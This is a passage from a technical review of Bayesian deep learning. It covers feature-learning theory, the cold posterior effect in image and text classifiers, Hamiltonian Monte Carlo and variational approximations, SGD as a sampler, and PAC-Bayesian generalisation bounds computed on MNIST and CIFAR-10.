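Rubin and colleagues sampled 200 networks by training them with Langevin dynamics on a teacher with a linear part and a smaller cubic part in the same hidden direction. The basic version used 150 inputs, 700 neurons and 3,000 examples. In this setup $u = n^2\sigma_a^2/(\sigma^4dN)$, so doubling the number of examples has the same effect on $u$ as halving the noise variance. When the noise variance fell to about 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic part, and some of their neurons aligned with the teacher while others did not. The distribution of weights approached the predicted one as the networks grew. A fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because it has to allow for every cubic function of the inputs, whereas these networks could reuse the direction they had learned from the linear part.

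A second experiment varied the width while keeping the noise fixed, with 600 examples and 50 networks of each size. Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 neurons produced the transition. At a width of 700, the test error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply, the usual sign of grokking. The narrower networks generalised better because the wider ones were closer to the kernel limit.

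Theories of this kind are better at predicting when learning starts than how well the network performs afterwards. Göring and colleagues compared their mean-field theory with Langevin-trained ReLU networks on sparse parity, where the label is the product of 4 out of 35 inputs. The theory treats all 512 neurons as draws from one distribution. It roughly predicted the number of examples at which learning began, but beyond that number the networks' error fell much faster than predicted.

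Only 9 of the 512 neurons had aligned strongly with the target. Göring and colleagues attribute this to competition between neurons. A neuron that happens to be better aligned receives larger updates and reduces the remaining error, so weight decay dominates the updates of the other neurons. Averaging over neurons removes this effect. They restored the effect by giving each input its own prior variance, which the theory adjusts to the data, so that large weights on useful inputs are penalized only lightly. The modified theory closely matched the networks' errors across sample sizes and noise levels.

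For the infinite-data limit, they proved that the noise variance at which learning starts scales as $1/\sqrt{dk}$ in the plain theory and $1/\sqrt k$ in the modified one, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the number of relevant inputs. With 35 inputs, the two scalings differ by a factor of about six. The proof assumes that the relevant inputs already have slightly larger weights than the rest. The modified prior also differs from the one the networks used, so the modified theory models how the neurons behave together rather than calculating their posterior exactly.

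*From Kernels to Features* (2025) finds that the leading-order averaged theory, which ignores fluctuations, is sufficient at $\gamma=1$, while the kernel scaling requires a correction for them. That comparison used a linearly separable task with 80 training examples, where a few specialised neurons may matter less than they do for parity.

In the parity experiments, the networks unexpectedly needed more examples to start learning at very low noise than at moderate noise, and the modified theory also reproduced this effect. Lowering the temperature to zero would therefore have delayed learning on this task.

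## Image classifiers: sampled posteriors, cold posteriors and ordinary training

In the models so far, a known teacher generated the data, so we could work out from theory how well the posterior at $T=1$ should predict. Nobody knows the true prior or noise level behind a collection of photographs, so posterior averaging is not guaranteed to be optimal, and only experiments can show whether it helps. Early large experiments suggested that it made predictions worse. Later experiments traced much of that result to the training recipe and to crude approximations of the posterior, but researchers still dispute whether anyone has properly sampled the posterior of a realistic network.

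### Better predictions below T = 1

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) studied two networks. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on 50,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs to sort images into ten classes. They trained a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior.

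Wenzel and colleagues sampled networks using Langevin dynamics with momentum, estimating each gradient from a small batch of 128 images or 32 reviews. To limit the effect of error in these estimates, they lowered the step size to zero in repeated cycles and kept one network from the end of each cycle. For the images, each cycle lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training set). A run of 1,500 epochs produced 27 ResNets, whose predicted probabilities they averaged.

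They cooled the whole posterior, from $T=1$ down to $T=0.0001$. At $T=1$ the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10. From just below about $T=0.1$ down to the lowest temperature, the averaged predictions were better than SGD's. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran the code and got 87.5% at $T=1$ and 91.1% at $T=0.1$. For the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between 0.01 and 0.2, and accuracy at $T=1$ was 81%.

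Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect. Setting $T=0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and shrinking the prior variance tenfold, and neither should help if the model is right. Researchers had been cooling their posteriors for years. In two of the four earlier sampling papers that Wenzel and colleagues list, the cooling came from a mistake in the code.

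The SGD baselines were well-tuned ordinary training runs, not exact MAP estimates of the sampled posteriors, so they were harder to beat than MAP would have been. The ResNet baseline used a weight penalty that corresponds to a prior variance of at most 0.01, while the sampler used a prior variance of 1. The CNN-LSTM baseline minimised the sampler's energy, but it began to overfit after about ten epochs, and the reported figure is its best test result from any epoch.

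Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. The sampler's momentum and gradient statistics agreed well with the values that theory predicts for a correct simulation. Cold posteriors stayed best at every batch size from 32 to 256 images, and an asymptotic analysis indicated that averaging more networks would not close the gap. The remaining possible causes were the prior and the likelihood, and they had direct evidence against the prior. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from the prior tends to assign nearly all photographs to the same few classes. The effect also grew with the depth and width of a simpler network, as expected if the prior's faults accumulate with the number of weights.

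### Sixty million epochs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues tried to remove doubts about the sampler by using far more computation. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and follows its motion over the energy surface in many small steps. HMC then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the finite step size. They computed every gradient on the whole training set, so there was no batch noise.

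They chose the length of each trajectory so that, for a Gaussian with the prior's width, the end point would be an independent draw. For a ResNet-20 with prior variance 1/5, this took 70,248 steps per sample, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarding 50 samples from each and keeping 240 from each. The total computation was equal to more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The training set had 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, and the network's normalisation layers treated each image separately.

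| Method | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Same top prediction as HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, samples averaged | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Langevin sampling with small batches, averaged | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field Gaussian approximation | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

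The 94.0% in the first row is the agreement between one HMC chain and the other two, so it is roughly the most another method could achieve.

At $T=1$, averaging over the posterior beat a single trained network by six percentage points. Much of the gain comes from averaging, since averaging over 50 SGD networks recovers five of the six points. Izmailov and colleagues point out that individual HMC samples are worse than SGD solutions because they have higher training loss. A single sample was also worse than the MAP estimate in the linear-Gaussian model.

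The weakness of individual samples matters more when the test images differ from the training images. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on clean handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on digits with heavy random noise. The SGD network still recognised nearly 60% of them, but a single HMC sample recognised only about 20%, and averaging could no longer make up the difference. Sampling at $T=0.001$ brought the accuracy close to that of SGD. Cooling can therefore help on unfamiliar inputs even if ordinary test images don't require it.

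For the film reviews, they ran HMC at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10. Accuracy and likelihood on test data were highest at $T=1$. Cooling improved only calibration, and only slightly. This contradicts the earlier result for the same network. They also ran the original sampler on this task with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with the published 81%.

### Augmented images and curated labels

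On CIFAR-10 the original code did reproduce the cold posterior effect, so Izmailov and colleagues could look for its cause by changing one part of the setup at a time. Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, a standard practice called data augmentation. They had also used batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch and so makes it less clear what the likelihood means.

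| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling from $T=1$ to $T=0.1$ helps by about four points with augmentation and hurts by two to three points without it, whichever normalisation the network uses. Augmentation adds at most about one point at $T=1$ but six to nine points at $T=0.1$.

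A plausible explanation is that the sampler gives the data too little weight. It uses many versions of each photograph but counts their combined misfit as a single observation. If the versions were $k$ independent observations, the misfit should count $k$ times. Some earlier work had used a temperature of 1/5 for roughly this reason. But a photograph and its mirror image are not independent observations, so no value of $k$ is clearly right. The argument also justifies sharpening only the likelihood, whereas cooling narrows the prior as well.

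Data augmentation may not fully explain the cold posterior effect. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) cite work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even when the model treated augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. Wenzel and colleagues also found the effect in a ResNet with a clean likelihood, though they called that experiment slightly inconclusive. However, Izmailov and colleagues consider the $T=1$ results in the appendix of Wenzel and colleagues' paper near-optimal when augmentation and batch normalisation are both off.

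Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the labels are unusually clean. Suppose the makers of a data set keep a photograph only if three annotators, working independently, give it the same label. If each picks label $y$ with probability $p(y|x)$, all three do so with probability $p(y|x)^3$. The misfit for each photograph kept should then count three times, and a sampler that counts it once is too uncertain. If 90% of annotators would call an image a cat and 10% would call it a dog, a unanimous label is "cat" 99.9% of the time.

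This is also an argument for sharpening the likelihood with the prior fixed. The augmentation experiment limits how much curation can explain. The labels were equally curated in all four rows of the table, so if curation were the main cause, cooling should also have helped without augmentation.

### Better priors or better approximations

Experiments with other priors have given mixed results. Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that priors matched to a network's architecture changed both its accuracy and the strength of the cold posterior effect. With HMC on the film reviews, however, Izmailov and colleagues got 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. A wide range of prior variances worked about equally well and always gave better results than SGD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior produces overconfident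 networks that disagree with one another, so their average is still well calibrated.

Cheng and colleagues varied both the prior and the posterior approximation. They tested four prior families on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The approximation mattered much more than the prior family, which made little difference. The cold posterior effect was especially pronounced for mean-field methods, which give each weight its own independent Gaussian.

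Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show why cooling helps such an approximation even if the prior and likelihood are exactly right. In linear regression with posterior covariance $\Sigma$, the best mean-field approximation has the correct mean and gives parameter $j$ the variance

$$\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}} .$$

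This is the variance the parameter would have if all the others were known. It understates each parameter's uncertainty, but the approximation also drops the correlations between parameters, and those correlations can make a prediction much more certain than the individual parameters are.

Suppose 1,000 parameters have independent standard Gaussian priors, and one measurement of their sum has noise variance 100. The measurement reduces the exact variance of the sum from 1,000 to $1/(0.001+0.01) \approx 91$. In the mean-field approximation, each parameter has variance $1/1.01$, so the sum still has variance 990. Cooling this approximation multiplies all its variances by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged, so $T \approx 0.092$ gives the sum the correct variance.

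Odgers and colleagues prove that, when the prior has equal variance in all directions, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact variance. But in directions that the data do not cover, the approximation is overconfident, and cooling makes it more so. For example, the difference between two of the parameters above has an exact variance of 2, but the approximation at $T=0.092$ gives 0.18. Odgers and colleagues accordingly find that a temperature above 1 can work better for test inputs unlike the training data.

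Duffield and colleagues found the same difference between approximations in a neural network with 2.7 million weights on the film-review task. Gaussian approximations did much better below $T=1$, while samplers based on Langevin dynamics showed only a very mild cold posterior effect. They conclude, like Izmailov and colleagues, that the effect comes more from crude approximations than from the posterior itself. This explanation fits the film-review and mean-field results well, but it does not account for the CIFAR-10 table, where augmentation reversed which temperature worked better for the same sampler.

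### Did the chains cover the posterior?

Using HMC as a reference assumes that its chains found the regions with most of the probability. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a statistic called $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the pooled samples with the variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if each chain varies as much as all of them together. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on the film reviews. $\hat R$ was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but it was very large for some, which means that the chains were sampling different distributions of those weights.

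Lucius Bushnaq, in the blog post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that sampling should be judged by the networks' weights rather than their predictions, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. On this view, simple functions correspond to exponentially more weight settings than complicated ones, and a correct sampler would spend its time in the large regions they occupy. Chains could agree in their predictions and still spend too much time in small regions where networks generalise badly. A commenter agreed and called the error elementary, but offered no further evidence.

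HMC beat SGD by six points on ordinary test images. It did worse only on corrupted images, where the training data no longer represent the task and Bayesian theory gives no guarantee. Part of Bushnaq's case rests on misreading these results as HMC generalising worse than SGD, which would be surprising for a true posterior average. Jumps between basins are a problem if they are too rare, because the chains' starting points then determine how much weight each basin gets. Bushnaq suggests that the jumps are too rapid, but with HMC's accept-or-reject step, frequent jumps would lead to the correct proportions.

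The objection about coverage still holds after these corrections. In the two-basin example, chains that never crossed would not reveal that one basin had $2^{1000}$ times the volume of the other. If they all started in the same basin, $\hat R$ would look perfect. Poor mixing in the weights does not prove that the chains have missed anything relevant to prediction, because swapping two hidden units, with all their connections, gives a different weight vector that computes the same function. A chain's weights can fail the $\hat R$ test only because it never visits these swapped copies. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered regions could hold most of the posterior mass.

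Data generated by a teacher network allow a stricter check, because the right answer is partly known. Wenzel and colleagues generated labels from small networks drawn from the prior, with one to three hidden layers of ten units. Predictions should then be best at $T=1$, and they were with both HMC and the less computationally demanding Langevin sampler. Izmailov and colleagues drew a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, generated 120 noisy observations from it and ran two chains. The chains' predictions were almost identical, and the true function lay within three standard deviations of the mean.

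But both chains in that test started from small random weights, so they could have missed the same region. Starting another chain from the teacher's own weights, which are already an exact draw from the posterior, can expose this problem. If a chain from a random start settles at a different training loss or test error from the teacher-started chain, it has not equilibrated. Such a difference can last a long time, as it did in the matrix-tensor model and the quadratic networks. A sampler that succeeds on a small teacher may still fail on photographs, whose energy surface may be much rougher.

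### Ensembles as samplers

Running many chains in parallel is one way to reach more basins. The most common form is the deep ensemble, which trains the same network from several random starts and averages the predictions. Each member follows gradient descent, the zero-temperature limit of Langevin dynamics, so the ensemble finds several minima but does not explore the region around any of them. Duffield and colleagues turn the ensemble into a sampler by adding Langevin noise at the posterior's temperature, which is $1/n$ when the energy is divided by $n$. Each member becomes a draw from the posterior if it runs long enough. On the film reviews, this parallel sampler slightly outperformed a single long chain, and lowering its temperature made the predictions worse.

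They also applied it to a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, training 218 million of them on science textbooks. They tested whether the model's uncertainty could distinguish English statements from the same statements translated into Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single SGD run scored 0.80. Ten parallel samples scored 0.95 when uncertainty was measured by disagreement between the samples. But SGD predicted the English text slightly better, with a loss of 4.20 against 4.4. A single long chain gave no better measure of uncertainty than SGD, probably because it stayed in one basin.

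Duffield and colleagues note that the added noise is very small when $n$ is large, so an ordinary ensemble already approximates the posterior in some sense. The noise is small in a single step, but it acts on every weight and accumulates over steps. In a Gaussian basin it raises the energy by half a nat per parameter, which is a large total when there are more parameters than observations. The basin each ensemble member reaches also depends on its starting point, unless it runs long enough to cross between basins.

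### Does ordinary training behave like a sampler?

Even without added noise, SGD is random because each step uses a different batch. With learning rate $\eta$, batch size $B$ and covariance $C$ of the gradients of individual examples, one step adds noise with covariance $\eta^2C/B$. Langevin dynamics at temperature $T$ would add noise with variance $2T\eta$ in every direction. SGD therefore behaves as if it had a temperature of about $\eta C/(2B)$, which differs between directions and changes as the weights move.

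The predictions of trained networks are still quite close to those of the sampled posterior. In the HMC comparison, an ensemble of 50 SGD networks agreed with HMC as often as the Langevin sampler did, and more often than the mean-field approximation. A single SGD network agreed less often, as would a single sample from the posterior.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how likely SGD and random sampling of weights are to produce the same function, meaning the labels a network assigns to a set of test images. They trained many networks to estimate how often SGD arrives at each function that fits the training data. They then used Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks, to estimate how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same function. The two probabilities correlated strongly, and both favoured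 simple functions with low error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that prior volume is the main reason these networks generalise, and that batch size, learning rate and optimiser make smaller differences. However, the Gaussian-process estimate is an approximation, and it describes networks in the kernel limit, where hidden weights hardly change.

Experiments on degenerate landscapes show how those differences can become large. Take a model with one parameter that predicts $\theta^2x$, and train it on 10,000 examples whose inputs $x$ and labels $y$ are independent standard Gaussians. The posterior for $\theta$ has a width of about $n^{-1/4} = 0.1$. Near zero, a step of SGD on a single example is approximately

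$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta\,(1+2\eta\,xy),$$

so the noise is proportional to $\theta$ and disappears at zero. The logarithm of $|\theta|$ falls by $2\eta^2$ per step on average, or about half a per cent at a learning rate of 0.05. After one pass through the data, $\theta$ is typically about twenty orders of magnitude smaller than at the start. Langevin noise, which is equally strong everywhere, would have kept it near 0.1. Zero is not always the MAP estimate either. In about half of all such data sets, $x$ and $y$ happen to be positively correlated, and the training loss is lowest at two nonzero values of $\theta$.

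In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé (2024) ran SGD on landscapes with one or two parameters and compared its final distribution with the low-temperature posterior. SGD got stuck at points that were degenerate in every direction, but escaped from points that were degenerate in only some directions by moving along the others. Near a critical point of their models, the covariance of the noise was proportional to the curvature, so there was almost no noise in flat directions. How far the final distribution differed from the posterior depended on the learning rate and on the number and degree of the degenerate directions. Real networks have many more directions in which to escape, so these examples show only that SGD can behave differently from a sampler.

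An experiment by Wenzel and colleagues suggests that training and sampling stay close to each other in a real network. They trained a ResNet-20 with SGD, switched to Langevin sampling for 500 epochs and then switched back. The final SGD phase recovered the original accuracy, so sampling had not moved the network to a region where gradient descent led to worse solutions.

### How prior volume bounds the test error

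If training resembles sampling, bounds on the error of a posterior sample may help explain why trained networks generalise. Parameter counts cannot explain this, because the same networks can fit random labels. The relevant difference between real and random labels is how much of the prior fits them well.

Let $L(\theta)$ now be an average training loss between 0 and 1, and write $b$ for the number that multiplies it in the exponent, so that the Gibbs posterior is

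$$p_b(\theta) = \frac{e^{-bL(\theta)}\,p(\theta)}{Z_b} .$$

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, start from a standard result in learning theory, the PAC-Bayesian theorem. It limits the gap between training and test error by the log of the ratio between the posterior and prior densities at the sampled parameters. Here that log ratio is $-bL(\theta)-\log Z_b$. Since the derivative of $-\log Z_b$ with respect to $b$ is the mean training loss,

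$$-\log Z_b = \int_0^b \mathbb{E}_t[L]\,dt = A,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the Gibbs posterior with $t$ in place of $b$. $A$ is the area under the curve of training loss as the temperature falls. If a sample has zero training loss, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected loss on new data is at most

$$\frac{2}{n}\Big(A+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big).$$

A network that fits real labels well even at high temperatures has a small area. With random labels, the loss stays high until the temperature is low, so the area is large even though the final training loss may be just as small.

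The connection with volume comes from Maurer's 2025 paper. Let $\varphi(\epsilon)$ be the prior probability of a training loss of at most $\epsilon$. Those parameters alone contribute at least $e^{-b\epsilon}\varphi(\epsilon)$ to $Z_b$, so for every $\epsilon$

$$A \le b\,\epsilon + \log\frac{1}{\varphi(\epsilon)} .$$

If a large volume of parameter space fits the data well, the posterior spreads over it and its density is nowhere much higher than the prior's. A sample from the posterior then contains little information about the particular training set, so it cannot have fitted much of the noise.

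At zero temperature, $b$ goes to infinity with the prior fixed, so only the likelihood is sharpened. If the parameters that fit the training data perfectly have positive prior probability $V$, the bound stays finite, with $\log(1/V)$ in place of $A$. This condition holds for linear classifiers when a margin separates the classes, as in the version space of a perceptron. With 10,000 examples, $V = e^{-100}$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 2.2%. A prior probability of about $10^{-44}$ is therefore enough for good generalisation, but far too small to measure by drawing networks at random.

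If the perfect fits have no volume, the bound on $A$ eventually fails because it grows with $b$. When $\varphi(\epsilon)$ shrinks like $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, the best choice of $\epsilon$ is $\lambda/b$, and the bound grows like $\lambda\log b$. The bound also gives no guarantee for a MAP estimate, because a single point has no prior volume.

### The bounds on real images

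Maurer and colleagues estimated the area by running Langevin dynamics at a series of temperatures, from $b=0$ to $b=64{,}000$. They used 8,000 training images and binary tasks, with low versus high digits for MNIST and animals versus vehicles for CIFAR-10. The sampled errors and bounds in the table are for the lowest temperature.

| Data and network | Test error, SGD | Test error, sampled networks | Computed bound |
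|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 3.6% | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 3.6% | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet-5) | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 14.2% | 17.2% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 14.2% | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (VGG-16) | 9.3% | 9.0% | 20.3% |

With random labels, the two-layer networks still reached a training error of about 10%, but the bound correctly stayed above 50%. Behaviour at high temperature also predicted the ranking at low temperature. At $b=1{,}000$, the bounds for the three MNIST networks were 8.9% for LeNet-5, 17.7% for the network with two hidden layers and 23.5% for the one with three, and their sampled errors at low temperature ranked in the same order.

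Among the fully connected networks, those trained with SGD made between a sixth and a third fewer errors than the sampled ones. The results for the linear-Gaussian model and the perceptron would also suggest that a point estimate makes fewer errors than a single draw. The convolutional networks showed almost no difference.

These computed bounds are not rigorous. A proof would require Langevin steps of about $10^{-7}$ even for the smallest network, but the experiments used steps of 0.005 to 0.01. Maurer and colleagues used random labels, whose true error rate is 50%, to correct for the resulting sampling error. They found the factor by which the estimated area could shrink before the bound for random labels fell below 50%, then multiplied the area for real labels by the same factor. This assumes that the sampler's errors distort both areas in the same proportion. The factor was 0.77 for the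 two-layer MNIST network but only 0.08 for LeNet-5, so the tightest bound in the table comes from reducing the estimated area to about a twelfth.
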